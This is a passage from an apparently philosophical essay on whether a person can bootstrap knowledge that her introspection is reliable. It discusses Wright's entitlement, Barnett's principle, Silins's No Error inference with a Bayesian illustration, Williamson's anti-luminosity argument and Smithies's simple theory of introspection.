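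She might still hope to turn her trust into a belief supported by evidence. *Entitlement leaching and counter closure* describes a similar worry, called "alchemy", that a person could deduce a cornerstone from her ordinary beliefs and so acquire evidence for something she had only been entitled to accept. Wright responds by restricting closure. On his view, warrant in the broad sense carries over to what a person knows her beliefs to entail, but evidence need not. Marta's last step is inductive, because ten true reports don't entail that her introspection is reliable. Wright would therefore need either a similar restriction on induction or a reason to reject one of her earlier steps.

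Either way, the simple diagnosis is no longer enough, because if everyone has prior support for introspection, Marta hasn't broken Barnett's principle. The fault in her argument must lie elsewhere. Barnett's version of the principle for degrees of confidence can still help, as his example of Charles shows. Charles knows that his barometer is either 95 per cent reliable or perfect, and he thinks the two equally likely. He becomes certain of a hundred readings in a row and concludes that the barometer is perfect. Barnett objects that he should have been only 97.5 per cent confident in each reading. If a perfect instrument had confirmed all hundred readings, Charles would have been more than 99 per cent confident that his barometer is perfect, but trusting the readings alone should leave him 50 per cent confident. Marta's record would likewise give her no reason to think herself more reliable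 if her entitlement came with a similar estimate of her reliability. But an entitlement of Wright's kind to accept something has no bearing on how likely that thing is to be true, so it isn't clear that it could supply such an estimate.

Barnett looks for a different way to answer doubts about one's own faculties. He first considers Keith DeRose's defence of Descartes, who used reason to show that reason is trustworthy. DeRose pointed out that reasoning might have led Descartes to the opposite conclusion, so the favourable conclusion could be some evidence that reason is trustworthy. Barnett is pessimistic about this defence for two reasons. If an islander is equally likely to be a knight or a fool, his claim to be a knight raises the probability that he is one only to two thirds, which is too low for belief. And Descartes was worried about a demon who had made his reason go systematically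 wrong, in which case he would still have concluded that it was trustworthy. Marta can't use DeRose's defence anyway, because reliability is not a state of mind that she could find herself in at a given moment, so she can't tell directly by introspection whether her introspection is reliable.

Barnett prefers to exempt a person's own faculties from his principle. Since he also holds that bootstrapping is bad only when it violates the principle, he expects no further objection to using those faculties to verify themselves. Introspection seems as internal as any faculty could be. If it is exempt, his reductionism gives a reason to reject Roxanne's argument but not Marta's, and anyone who finds Marta's equally worthless will have to object to what she infers from her reports.

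## The view that reports justify but the inference does not

Silins makes an objection of this kind in *Introspection and Inference*. He thinks a person can be justified in believing something about her own mind, and that this justification need not rest on prior support for the reliability of her introspection. But he denies that she can become justified in thinking introspection has not misled her by inferring this from such a belief. He develops this view for beliefs, not for feelings such as cold, so we need a new example for Marta. Suppose she is packing for a trip. Her sister asks when the flight leaves, and Marta judges that it leaves at 1.20.

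### Judging and believing

Silins uses "judgement" for a conscious act, such as sincerely telling someone that the flight leaves at 1.20 or silently thinking so. He uses "belief" for a standing state, which a person can be in without thinking about the matter. Most people believed a minute ago that Paris is in France, but hardly any of them were judging that it is. A standing belief involves dispositions to act and reason in certain ways. If Marta believes that her flight leaves at 1.20, she will tend to book a taxi for the morning and turn down an invitation to lunch.

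Silins's thesis develops an observation by Gareth Evans. Someone who wants to know whether she thinks there will be a third world war considers the same facts about the world as someone who wants to know whether there will be one. Evans claimed that this procedure necessarily gives her knowledge of her own mind. Silins thinks that is too strong. His thesis, which he calls Transparency, claims only that when a person judges that p, where "p" stands for any claim, her judgement gives her immediate justification to believe that she believes that p. The justification is propositional, so Marta has it even if she never considers what she believes. Other evidence can defeat it, such as her therapist's opinion that she doesn't believe that p.

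On this view, Marta doesn't reason from the fact that the flight leaves at 1.20 to the conclusion that she believes it does. In *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, Silins points out that people do not normally gain knowledge by inference from a falsehood. But Marta can know what she believes about her flight even if it leaves at 2.40.

Marta also doesn't need a general premise, such as that she believes whatever she judges. People do use such premises to find out what others believe. An onlooker who sees that a man's trousers are on fire can infer that he believes they are, because people notice such things. To show that Marta's own case is different, Silins imagines people who have the concept of belief but are convinced that there are no judgements. They would be unlikely to rely on a premise about their judgements, but their judgements would still put them in a good position to say what they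 believe.

### "P and I don't believe that p"

The main evidence for Transparency is that it is usually irrational to judge "my flight leaves at 1.20 and I don't believe that it does". Philosophers call this Moore's paradox, after G. E. Moore. The claim could easily be true of Marta, since plenty of flights leave at times she has no beliefs about, so it is not obvious why she shouldn't judge it.

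According to Silins, if Marta judges the whole sentence, she judges both halves. By Transparency, judging the first half gives her justification to believe that she believes the flight leaves at 1.20. In judging the second half, she denies that she believes this, so she goes against evidence she has just given herself, and in ordinary circumstances nothing defeats that evidence. Someone who judges "I do not exist and snow is white" makes a different mistake, because judging the first half gives her no reason to reject the second.

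The explanation allows for exceptions, which seems right. Silins adapts a case from David Velleman and Nishi Shah about a nervous passenger who works out that her plane will land safely but still can't bring herself to believe it. She has plenty of evidence about her state of mind, and she may be justified in judging "my plane will land safely, but I don't believe that it will".

Moore's paradox gives better support to the claim that judgements justify beliefs about beliefs than to the claim that they do so immediately. Someone who applies Barnett's principle to introspection could offer the same explanation, but add that Marta's judgement is evidence of what she believes only because she already has reason to think that her judgements reflect her beliefs. The example of the people who deny that there are judgements is meant to show that this addition is unnecessary. Silins also argues about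 perception, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, that a well-founded belief must be based on whatever justifies it, and that people do not seem to base their everyday beliefs on reasons for dismissing sceptical hypotheses. The same point would apply to introspection.

### The flight at 1.20

Suppose Marta makes the same slip as the traveller in Silins's example, and never believed that her flight leaves at 1.20. Perhaps 1.20 was the time of last week's train. Silins calls such a judgement a performance error, and he calls the justification fallible because such errors are possible.

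One might object that judging is itself a kind of conscious believing. Silins accepts that usage, but his claim is about standing beliefs. One might also say that Marta had the standing belief for a second or two. He admits he has no conclusive argument against this, but we don't need to posit a short-lived set of dispositions to explain anything in the story. Or one might deny that she really judged anything. He replies that she was then in a state that felt just like judging, which would give her the same fallible justification.

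Some philosophers hold instead that only a belief can give a person introspective justification to believe that she has that belief. If so, no such justification could lead her to a false conclusion. Silins replies with the example of a runner who has learned by introspection that when he believes his rival Nemesis will be in a race, he nearly always believes that he will lose. Today he believes that Nemesis is running and infers that he believes he will lose, but he doesn't believe he will lose. His conclusion about his own mind is false but justified, and nobody else could have reached it in the same way. The example concerns inference, so an opponent can still claim that *immediate* introspective justification is always infallible. Silins thinks that nobody has given a good argument for this.

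### The No Error inference

If Marta's judgement justifies her in believing that she believes the flight leaves at 1.20, she seems able to show very quickly that the judgement was not a slip. Silins calls the reasoning the No Error inference. In Marta's case it runs:

- Ground: Marta judges that her flight leaves at 1.20.
- Belief: "I believe that my flight leaves at 1.20."
- Transition: "If I believe that, then I did not just judge it while neither believing it nor being about to believe it."
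- No Introspective Error: "So I did not just judge it while neither believing it nor being about to believe it."

The first line is the state that justifies her in believing the second line, not a premise. The words "about to" are there because she judges first and describes her belief a moment later. If she acquired the belief in between, her description would be true, so she would not have made a mistake about her mind.

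This is a version of the combination step in Marta's original argument, and it gives rise to a challenge to Transparency:

- (A) If judgements give immediate justification for beliefs about beliefs, then a person can gain justification to believe No Introspective Error by making the No Error inference.
- (B) She cannot gain it in this way.
- (C) So judgements do not give immediate justification for beliefs about beliefs.

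The reason for accepting (A) is that such an inference would not beg the question, which is the obvious fault it could have, and it is hard to think of another. Marta would beg the question if her judgement justified the second line only because she already had justification to believe the last. But immediate justification does not depend on justification for anything else. To support (B), Silins compares the inference with trusting testimony. Suppose a stranger tells Marta that the museum is closed, and she has no other evidence. She can't become justified in believing that he told the truth by reasoning that the museum is closed and that he therefore didn't speak falsely when he said so.

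Some philosophers would reject (B), following Moore, who thought he could prove there is an external world by holding up his hands. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission and Transmission Failure in Epistemology* explains, they sometimes say that such an argument can justify its conclusion but cannot resolve doubt about it. It would be useless to someone who disbelieved the conclusion or was undecided. Silins is not persuaded, because the No Error inference looks just as bad when nobody is trying to resolve a doubt. He accepts (B) and rejects (A), so he has to find another fault in the inference.

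### Why the judgement makes an error more likely

Evidence for a claim can be evidence against something that the claim entails. Silins illustrates this with James Pryor's example of a Manx cat, which he describes as hairless, though Manx cats are usually tailless instead. In the corrected example, someone learns that Jones's pet has no tail. This makes it more likely that Jones has a Manx cat, but it can also make it less likely that he has a cat at all, because most cats have tails and guinea pigs do not.

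The No Error inference has the same structure. Let "error" mean that Marta has just judged that her flight leaves at 1.20 while neither believing it nor being about to believe it. If there has been an error, then she has made the judgement, so the probability of the judgement given an error is 1. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

P(error | judgement) = P(error) ÷ P(judgement).

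Marta was not certain beforehand that she would make this judgement, so P(judgement) is less than 1. She also thought she might make an error, so P(error) is more than 0. Dividing P(error) by P(judgement) therefore gives a number larger than P(error), so when she makes the judgement, she should become more confident that she has made an error.

This example uses invented numbers. It covers 100 occasions like this one, ignoring the cases in which Marta is about to acquire the belief.

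| | Judges "1.20" | Does not judge "1.20" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes it | 49 | 11 | 60 |
| Does not believe it | 1 | 39 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Before her sister asks, the probability is 0.5 that Marta will make the judgement, 0.99 that there will be no error, and 0.6 that she believes the flight leaves at 1.20. Once she makes the judgement, only the 50 occasions in the first column matter. One of these is an error, so the probability of no error falls to 0.98, while the probability that she has the belief rises to 0.98.

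Her judgement is therefore strong evidence for the second line of the inference and weak evidence against the last. She can still be very confident that she has made no error, since the probability of that is 0.98. But that confidence cannot come from the inference, because her evidence for its premise made her slightly less confident in its conclusion. Silins concludes that the inference fails because her justification is fallible, not because it is immediate. The probabilities would be the same if her judgement supported the second line only with the help of other beliefs.

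This diagnosis assumes that her judgement is her strongest new evidence. A defender of the inference might say that her evidence for the conclusion is the premise itself, that she believes the flight leaves at 1.20, which does rule out an error. Silins (2005) pointed out in *Transmission Failure Failure* that a person's justification for a conclusion can be her premise, and not just her justification for the premise. But in his later paper on Moore, he rejects this defence for perception. He finds it obscure how an inference could leave someone better placed to believe a conclusion when her experience should have made her less confident in it.

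### Ten inferences

Suppose Marta makes the No Error inference about ten of her beliefs, hoping to build up a track record. With the same invented numbers, each judgement lowers her confidence that she made no error in that case from 99 to 98 per cent. If the ten cases are independent, her confidence that she made no error in any of them falls from about 90 to about 82 per cent. She can't use this record as new support for the reliability of her introspection.

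But a hypothesis about reliability is more general than one about a single error. If Marta's judgements are a poor guide to her beliefs, it does not follow that she will judge that her flight leaves at 1.20, so the calculation above does not apply directly. Silins notices the same gap for perception. His argument works only against sceptical hypotheses that predict the experience in question, and he suggests that experience may not affect the probability of more general ones. The same seems true of Marta's ten judgements. If she is about as likely to say "1.20" whether or not her judgements usually match her beliefs, her saying it gives her no reason to prefer either possibility.

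### Barnett's four premises

Barnett argues that it is very hard to accept the first step of a bootstrapping argument and refuse the last. He divides Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge into four premises:

1. Roxanne's belief that the tank is full on the first day is justified.
2. If so, her belief that the gauge was correct on the first day is justified.
3. If so, her belief that the gauge made no errors in ten days is justified.
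4. If so, her belief that the gauge is reliable is justified.

Anyone who accepts all four claims must accept that Roxanne's belief in the gauge's reliability is justified. Barnett rejects the first claim because Roxanne has no prior reason to trust the gauge. In Marta's case, Silins accepts the counterpart of the first claim but objects to the counterpart of the second.

Someone who objects to the second premise can deny only transmission, and say that Roxanne cannot gain justification to believe that the gauge was correct by deducing it. Or they can deny closure as well, and say that she may have no such justification from any source. If a mechanic had already tested the gauge for her, closure could hold even if her deduction added nothing.

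The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transmission of Justification and Warrant* notes that most writers discuss transmission in terms of propositional justification, and only a few, including Silins (2005), focus on doxastic justification. The distinction matters because the four premises are about beliefs that Roxanne actually holds because of her reasoning. Someone who denies only transmission could say that Roxanne has good grounds to believe the gauge was correct but believes it because of a worthless deduction. Barnett concedes that there is some room for this position, but he directs his main argument at people who would also have to deny closure.

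That argument rests on Existence, the principle that at least one attitude to any claim is justified. Existence is weaker than the better-known Uniqueness thesis, that exactly one is. If closure failed in Roxanne's case, she could not justifiably take any attitude to the claim that the gauge was correct.

Some philosophers accept this result. Barnett reports that Pryor told him he wants to deny closure by denying Existence. Yuval Avnur thinks that people can be committed to the consequences of their beliefs without being justified in believing them, and Barnett interprets him as possibly denying Existence too. The result would be easier to accept if Roxanne had got into trouble through an earlier mistake, as someone who makes two incompatible promises can no longer do everything she ought to do. But according to the first premise, her belief about the tank is justified, so she has made no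 mistake that could explain why every attitude is now closed to her.

Denying the fourth premise leads to the same difficulty. Roxanne would be justified in believing that the gauge had been right ten times out of ten, but not in concluding that it is reliable. Barnett tries to show how odd this is by comparing the gauge with one that is almost always wrong. He adds that someone who read such a gauge once a day would have to live 19,000 years to have an even chance of seeing one correct reading.

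### How far Silins escapes

Silins accepts closure, so he agrees that if Marta has justification to believe that she believes the flight leaves at 1.20, and knows that this rules out an error, then she has justification to believe there was no error. He denies only that she can get this justification from the inference. On his view, then, she can justifiably take an attitude to the conclusion, namely belief, so the argument from Existence does not count against his view.

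But he needs another source for that justification. He favours a default entitlement to dismiss the possibility of error unless there is significant reason to suspect it, though he does not explain how people come to have this entitlement. Unlike Wright, he thinks people have justification to *believe* they are not in error, not merely a right to trust that they aren't.

Roxanne can't escape in this way, because she has no independent grounds for believing that the gauge is right, and nobody supposes that drivers are entitled by default to trust untested gauges. Marta also began the bootstrapping argument with no justification for believing that her introspection is reliable or that it isn't. Silins has to change that starting point, at least for particular errors.

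Judging by the invented numbers, he seems to have to alter it quite a lot. Marta ends up 98 per cent confident that she has the belief because she assumed at the start that 49 out of every 50 such judgements match a belief. If she had instead expected 25 errors in every 50, then on judging "1.20" she would be only 50 per cent confident that she believed it, less than the 60 per cent she started with. The judgement is evidence that she has the belief only if she already has a favourable estimate of how well her judgements reflect her beliefs. Barnett's principle for degrees of confidence has the same result.

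It remains disputed whether this prior estimate is part of what justifies Marta. Silins thinks it may always be present without contributing to her justification. Similarly, everyone who has justification to believe that she has hands also has justification to believe that all hands are hands, but the second is not what justifies the first. He also offers an explanation of why the two justifications would always occur together. Marta's judgement justifies her only if she has no reason to suspect an error, and in that case she is entitled by default to believe that there is no error.

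*Liberalism and Conservatism in the Epistemology of Perceptual Belief* (2010) accepts Silins's case about perception but raises a puzzle about why people should need the independent justification at all. It argues that the best answer involves accepting a version of Wright's view, which is consistent with Silins's. The comparison with hands does seem too easy, because nobody ever lacks justification to believe that all hands are hands, so we can't see what difference lacking it would make. But Marta's confidence in her judgements can be so low that her judgement stops supporting her belief. Silins can reply that she would then have a reason to suspect an error, which would defeat her justification. The probabilities don't settle the matter, because they show how confident she should be but not what her confidence rests on.

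His diagnosis is also narrower than Marta's original argument, because it applies only to fallible grounds. If radiance is true, her ground for believing she is cold is that she is cold. The hypothesis that she reported being cold when she wasn't rules out that ground rather than predicting it, so the calculation fails. To use his diagnosis against her ten reports about cold, hunger and the rest, a critic would first have to show that she can be in such states without thereby having justification to believe she is.

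## The view that mental states do not always make themselves known

The best-known argument that people can be in a mental state without being able to tell comes from Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000). It targets luminosity, so if it works, Marta can feel cold without being in a position to know that she does. Radiance concerns justification rather than knowledge, so her critics would have to show that the argument also works against radiance.

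### From dawn to noon

Suppose Marta wakes at six in the morning feeling freezing and sits by the window until noon, when she feels hot. She warms up so slowly that she notices no difference from one millisecond to the next. All morning she concentrates on whether she feels cold, so whenever she is in a position to know that she does, she knows it. Williamson argues that these three claims are inconsistent:

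- Luminosity: whenever Marta feels cold, she knows that she feels cold.
- Margin for error: whenever she knows that she feels cold, she still feels cold a millisecond later.
- Gradual change: she feels cold at six and does not feel cold at noon, and she gets from one to the other in tiny steps.

Marta feels cold at six. Luminosity implies that she knows this, and the margin for error then implies that she still feels cold a millisecond later. Repeating these two steps 21.6 million times leads to the false conclusion that she feels cold at noon. Williamson keeps the margin for error and rejects luminosity. He thinks the same reasoning works for almost any condition that can begin or end gradually, such as a pain that fades from agony to nothing.

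This argument looks like the old paradox in which one hair never makes the difference between being bald and not, so nobody is ever bald. But Weatherson (2004), in *Luminous Margins*, notes that the margin-for-error principle starts from what Marta knows, not just from what she feels. The argument therefore cannot get from dawn to noon without also assuming luminosity. Still, Berker, in *Luminosity Regained*, warns against accepting the margin-for-error principle just because it sounds right, since the principle about hairs sounds right too.

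Williamson supports it with the idea that knowledge must be safe, meaning that a person knows something only if she could not easily have believed it falsely. Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, gives the example of someone who looks out of the window and correctly believes that it is raining. Unknown to her, a prankster has put up a screen that shows a film of rain. She doesn't know that it is raining, because she would have believed it even if the rain had just stopped.

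Safety rules out false beliefs in similar situations, but it does not require that what Marta believes be true in all of them. If she stops believing that she feels cold at the moment she stops feeling cold, she never has a false belief, and the margin for error does not follow. Srinivasan replies that Marta might have stopped believing it at the right moment by luck. People tend to believe the same things in very similar situations. Someone who thinks that a jar of 1,000 marbles contains a lot of marbles will be disposed to think the same of a jar of 999. Likewise, Marta could easily have gone on believing for a millisecond too long that she felt cold, which is enough to make her belief unsafe.

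### Feelings that are also beliefs

This reply assumes that the belief could outlast the feeling. Weatherson describes a man, Mr Davis, for whom it could not. Mr Davis's brain is wired so that the state that constitutes his feeling cold also constitutes a belief that he feels cold. The belief stops when the feeling does, so he was never in danger of having that belief without the feeling.

Berker's version of the reply is more modest. It requires only that someone who has done everything she can to decide whether she feels cold won't believe she does unless it's true. Berker does not claim to have shown this, but he says Williamson cannot simply assume it is false, because philosophers who defend luminosity usually do so precisely because they think feelings and beliefs about them are closely connected. He accepts that Williamson's argument works for the temperature outside, since it would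 be an accident if someone's belief about the temperature changed at exactly the moment the temperature did. But he thinks this need not be an accident when the belief is about her own feelings.

Williamson's second version of the argument, based on degrees of confidence, allows for this connection. Srinivasan defends the principle behind it, that a person does not know something if, in some very similar situation, she would be almost as confident of it but wrong. Suppose that Marta stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold. A millisecond after the feeling stops, she will be almost as confident that she feels cold as she was just before, though she no longer does. So in the last millisecond of feeling cold, she did not know that she felt cold.

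Berker thinks this principle is too strict. He invents a unit of felt cold, the freezon, and imagines someone whose feeling of cold falls steadily from 50 freezons at dawn to minus 50 at noon, while her confidence that she feels cold falls at the same steady rate from 100 per cent to zero. She counts as feeling cold above 30 freezons and as believing that she does above 80 per cent confidence, so she stops believing that she feels cold exactly when she stops feeling cold. Berker says it would be absurd to call her unreliable.

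Srinivasan answers that such a person is not an especially good judge. At 20 freezons she no longer feels cold, but she is still 70 per cent confident that she does. Berker also considers someone whose confidence stays high and then drops very steeply, though without a jump. For this case Srinivasan gives the example of Mirra, who is looking at a row of real barns with a row of fake ones behind it. Mirra needs 70 per cent confidence to count as believing something. She is 70 per cent confident that the front row is a row of barns, and 69 per cent confident that the back row is. Srinivasan finds it "somewhat odd" to say that Mirra knows the front row is real.

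It is somewhat odd, but that is not much support for a principle with such large consequences. Williamson's conclusion is plausible, but he has not proved it. Defenders of luminosity are not in a strong position either. Srinivasan points out that many of them adopted the close connection between feelings and beliefs to save luminosity, so they cannot also use that connection as independent evidence. Weatherson thinks it is an open and partly empirical question whether real people are like Mr Davis.

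If Marta were like Mr Davis, she could also answer the complaint that she can only compare one introspective report with another. Her feeling cold would already be a belief that she feels cold, and she could compare her report with that belief. But Weatherson says that beliefs of this kind are always simple. To believe something as complex as "I feel cold if and only if it is Monday", Mr Davis needs a separate judgement, which can be mistaken. The conclusion that a certain report was true is also complex, so Marta would probably need a separate judgement to reach it.

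### Does the argument extend to justification?

Even if Williamson is right about knowledge, a critic who wants to use his argument against radiance needs a margin-for-error principle for justification. On this principle, Marta is justified in believing that she feels cold only if she still feels cold a millisecond later. Berker argues that there is no reason to accept this. Every situation is similar to itself, so a safe belief has to be true. If justified beliefs had to be safe, nobody could have a justified false belief, but people have them all the time. Berker may be justified in believing that his copy of Williamson's book is on his desk at home even if a burglar has just taken it. Similarly, Marta may still be justified in believing that she feels cold a few milliseconds after she has stopped feeling cold.

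Berker draws this conclusion about lustrousness, his counterpart of luminosity for justified belief. His argument leaves radiance more doubtful than lustrousness, because radiance requires the feeling itself to justify her in believing that she feels cold. Just after the feeling has gone, something else must be justifying her, such as her memory of having felt cold a moment ago. The same thing could have justified her just before the feeling went.

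Williamson's own theory of evidence has this result. He holds that a person's evidence consists of everything she knows and nothing else. If, in the last millisecond of feeling cold, Marta does not know that she feels cold, then on this theory her feeling cold is not part of her evidence. She may still know that she felt cold a minute ago and has hardly warmed up since, which makes it likely that she feels cold now. So she can have justification to believe that she feels cold, which is consistent with lustrousness, but radiance fails because the justification does not come from the feeling.

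Philosophers who reject this theory of evidence have another reason to doubt radiance. Smithies, who generally defends people's access to their own experiences, makes an exception for shades as exact as red-48. Similarly, when Marta barely feels cold, she may be unable to tell that feeling from one slightly too warm to count as feeling cold. So radiance seems likely to be false if it has to hold in every case.

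### Why clear cases are enough

But Marta does not need to know that she feels cold every time she does. Williamson's argument shows only that she feels cold without knowing it for at least one millisecond. The period would be longer with a wider margin for error, such as if she could know that she felt cold only when she would go on feeling cold for another ten minutes. If she felt cold from six until ten o'clock, she would then lack knowledge for the last ten of the 240 minutes, or about 4 per cent of the time. Weatherson observes that the counterexamples to luminosity are always borderline cases, and Srinivasan accepts that people still know what state they are in much of the time. The argument gives Marta no reason to doubt that she knew she felt cold at six, when she was freezing.

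She can therefore replace radiance with a weaker premise: if she is *clearly* cold, her being cold gives her justification to believe that she is cold. The rest of her argument can stay the same, as long as her ten reports are about clear cases. She does not have to know beforehand that the cases are clear, just as she did not have to know beforehand that her reports were true.

But people also stop being *clearly* cold gradually, so by Williamson's reasoning, Marta will not always know whether a case is clear. If she unknowingly includes a borderline case, she will lack justification for one of her ten conclusions, and so for the claim that all ten reports were true. She could avoid most of this risk by reporting only strong sensations, or allow for it by concluding only that nearly all of her reports were true.

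The new premise also limits what Marta can conclude. Her ten reports about obvious sensations show little about how well she judges faint ones, just as an eye test with only the largest letters would show little about how well someone reads small print. But if most of what people report about themselves is fairly obvious, she could still conclude that her introspection is reliable for most everyday purposes. Learning this from an hour's introspection would be as surprising as learning the original conclusion.

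To block the argument, then, a critic must claim that hardly any mental states justify Marta in believing that she is in them, even when they are strong and she is attending to them. Showing that radiance has exceptions is not enough, even if the exceptions include whole kinds of state. If moods never justified her in believing that she was in them, Marta could leave out boredom and annoyance, report more aches and itches instead, and draw a conclusion about sensations only.

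Williamson's argument does not support such a sweeping conclusion. The demand for prior support would, but it has its own difficulties and does not depend on the example of the slowly warming morning. Evidence that people often misjudge even their strong feelings would not be enough by itself either, because radiance requires only that they have good grounds, not that they use them well.

### Knowing what one has reported

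A critic might do better to attack self-awareness, the premise that if Marta reports that she is cold, she has justification to believe that she has made that report. Her report is a belief about her own mind, so the premise raises the question of whether people can always tell what they believe. In *Luminous, Ergo Bright Beliefs*, De Rizzo (2025) argues that Williamson has not shown that they sometimes can't.

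De Rizzo also discusses brightness, a weaker property than luminosity. A state is bright if, whenever a person is in it, she is in a position to *believe* that she is. Brightness alone would not give Marta self-awareness, because being in a position to believe something is not the same as having good grounds for it. Luminosity would give her self-awareness, on the usual view that anyone in a position to know something also has justification to believe it.

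De Rizzo applies Williamson's argument to the same kind of morning but asks whether Marta can always tell that she *believes* she feels cold. He accepts for the sake of argument that Srinivasan is right about feelings, and suggests two ways in which beliefs might differ.

A person's confidence that she believes something might be all or nothing. On this proposal, if Marta is confident enough that she feels cold to count as believing it, she is certain that she believes it, and otherwise she has no confidence that she does. Srinivasan's argument needs a similar situation in which Marta is only slightly less confident that she believes she feels cold, and the proposal rules that out.

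The other possibility is that Marta's confidence that she believes something always equals her confidence in the thing itself. De Rizzo compares this with a device that displays the readings of a thermometer in a warming liquid. He thinks the device can know that the thermometer reads 20 degrees even if it will read 21 a moment later, because the device follows every change. But the comparison has a weakness, because Marta can make a kind of mistake that a device displaying the right reading at every moment never would. If she needs 80 per cent confidence to count as believing something, and she is 70 per cent confident that she feels cold, then she will be 70 per cent confident that she has a belief she doesn't have.

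The all-or-nothing proposal avoids this problem, but it is uncertain whether it is true of people. De Rizzo points out that several theories of how people know their own beliefs lead to one proposal or the other. He also cites psychological studies in which people's ability to tell stimuli apart correlates with their ability to judge whether they answered correctly, although he accepts that this evidence is indirect and inconclusive.

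Marta can leave open whether Williamson's argument works for beliefs. Even if it does, she has trouble telling what she believes only when she is about to gain or lose a belief. If she deliberately and confidently judges that she is cold, she has no such trouble telling what she has judged.

### Knowing that one has introspected

It is harder for Marta to know that introspection produced the judgement, since people can also form beliefs about their own minds from testimony. She wants a conclusion about introspection, so she should count only introspective reports, and she needs some justification for believing that hers are introspective.

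Silins takes up this problem in *The Evil Demon in the Lab*, where he distinguishes how reliable introspection is from how reliably people can tell that they are introspecting. He counts a person's judgement about their own mind as introspective if they reach it in a way that nobody else could. The judgement may depend partly on sight or testimony, but not only on sources that other people could use.

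Silins argues that people can be wrong about whether they have introspected, using a story of Rogers Albritton's that resembles Churchland's spy. A student, blindfolded for a fraternity initiation, expects a razor to be drawn across his throat. When he feels an icicle instead, he judges for an instant that he is in pain. A defender of infallibility might say that this judgement was not introspective, because the student was relying on what he had been told about the razor. Silins adds that the student also judges, by introspection, that he introspected his pain. The student therefore makes an introspective error either way, about his pain if the first judgement was introspective, or about whether he had introspected if it was not.

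Silins's other example concerns hunger, which was on Marta's list. In 2005 Brian Wansink and colleagues served people soup for lunch, giving some of them bowls that secretly refilled as they ate. The people with these bowls ate 73 per cent more soup than the others but gave similar ratings of how hungry and full they were. Silins thinks they probably felt fuller than the others and judged their hunger by how much soup seemed to be gone, a method anyone else at the table could have used. He also assumes that, if asked, they would have said they were introspecting.

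This is weak evidence, because nobody asked the participants how they had reached their ratings, and seeing the soup may have changed how full they felt, although Silins doubts that it could have had such a large effect. He also warns that dubious research practices have damaged the standing of much of Wansink's work, though the critics he cites did not directly challenge this experiment. But people could certainly make the mistake that Silins describes. If Marta judged that she was hungry because it was one o'clock and she hadn't had lunch, her report might well match how she felt, but the match would support the reliability of judging hunger by the clock rather than by introspection.

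Many philosophers would say that she could not tell by introspection which of these she had done, because that depends on what caused her judgement, and they think introspection does not reveal causes. They often cite a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people supposedly explained their choice between identical pairs of stockings by saying that one pair was smoother or silkier. Silins points out that Nisbett and Wilson's paper gives no examples of the reasons people offered.

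He thinks introspection sometimes does reveal causes. A person who carefully reasons her way to a belief can usually tell, without any evidence that others could use, that she has done so. He also cites experiments by Gabriel Reyes and Jérôme Sackur, which suggest that people can sometimes introspect how they directed their attention while looking for something.

If Silins is right, Marta can know by introspection that she has introspected, though not infallibly. He compares this with learning of an earthquake from a newspaper that sometimes misspells names. In clear cases such as starvation, he thinks a person could still be well placed to know that she had introspected her hunger, even if people were generally poor at telling whether they had. But he allows that learning about experiments like Wansink's may undermine a person's knowledge of when she introspects, so Marta's reading could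 undermine hers.

On this view, she uses introspection three times for each item in her record: to tell that she is cold, that she has judged that she is cold, and that the judgement was introspective. Roxanne's case is simpler, because she can see that her readings come from the gauge.

If Silins is wrong, Marta has to find out in some other way which of her reports are introspective, perhaps from psychologists who study how people make such judgements. Her argument would then no longer rely on introspection alone. Or she could ignore the question and conclude only that her judgements about her own mind are mostly true, however she makes them. For that, she would need to know only what she had judged. But this weaker conclusion seems no better justified than the original one.

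## The view that the argument can succeed

Someone could also accept all five premises and hold that Marta can learn that her introspection is reliable by introspecting in her kitchen for an hour. One reason is that nobody can seem to feel cold when she doesn't, whereas a gauge can read "full" when the tank is empty. Another is that people may have only circular arguments for the reliability of introspection, perception or memory, in which case rejecting all such arguments leads to scepticism.

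### The simple theory

In *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, Declan Smithies holds that someone who is in pain, or is thinking about rhubarb, has a way of knowing this just by being in that state. Perception is different, because the fact that a tomato is red does not by itself justify anyone in believing that it is red. A person has to see the tomato, and their visual experience could misrepresent its colour. But when Marta feels cold, on his view, she has no separate experience of the feeling that could misrepresent it. The feeling is both what her belief is about and what justifies it. Smithies credits Christopher Peacocke with the similar claim that a pain can itself be a person's reason for judging that he is in pain.

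This makes introspective justification unusual. Marta has it whenever she feels cold, as radiance requires, and never when she doesn't feel cold, so it can't support a false belief. Smithies also argues that other evidence can't defeat it. David Armstrong imagined a brain technician who tells someone, based on neural evidence, that she is wrong to believe she seems to see something green. Smithies says that if she is wrong, she had no introspective justification for the technician to defeat, and if she is right, her justification more plausibly defeats the technician's testimony than the other way around.

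The theory covers experiences and beliefs, but not the unconscious representations that cognitive scientists use to explain abilities such as parsing a sentence. Smithies (2016), in *Belief and Self‐Knowledge*, defends including beliefs partly because he thinks doing so solves Moore's paradox. Gertler (2022), in *Smithies on Self-Knowledge of Beliefs*, examines what she calls his "striking thesis" that rational thinkers will know all their beliefs. Smithies treats this self-knowledge as an ideal of rationality, so he can allow that real people fall short of it.

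His main argument for the theory concerns epistemic akrasia, which is having beliefs that conflict with one's beliefs about what one should believe. In a later summary, also called *A Simple Theory of Introspection*, he gives the example of thinking "p, and it's an open question whether I have justification to believe that p", which he considers clearly irrational.

Suppose that feeling cold justifies Marta in believing that the room is cold, and that she knows that she has this justification if and only if she feels cold. If she could feel cold without being in a position to know it, she might have good reason to suspend judgement about whether she felt cold. She would then have justification both to believe that the room was cold and to suspend judgement about whether she had justification to believe it, so she could rationally be akratic. Smithies thinks that this is impossible, so he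 concludes that people are always in a position to know about the mental states that determine what they have justification to believe. The simple theory explains how people can be in that position.

But akrasia may sometimes be rational. Suppose a doctor correctly concludes from a patient's symptoms that he has appendicitis, and a trustworthy colleague then tells her that she is too tired to judge what symptoms show. The symptoms still support her diagnosis, but she now has reason to doubt that they do. Some philosophers would say she can rationally keep the diagnosis while having this doubt. Anyone who accepts Williamson's argument about the slowly warming morning can say something similar about Marta when she barely feels cold. But Marta needs only clear cases, and Smithies's argument is more convincing about those.

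### Introspecting a thing and introspecting a fact

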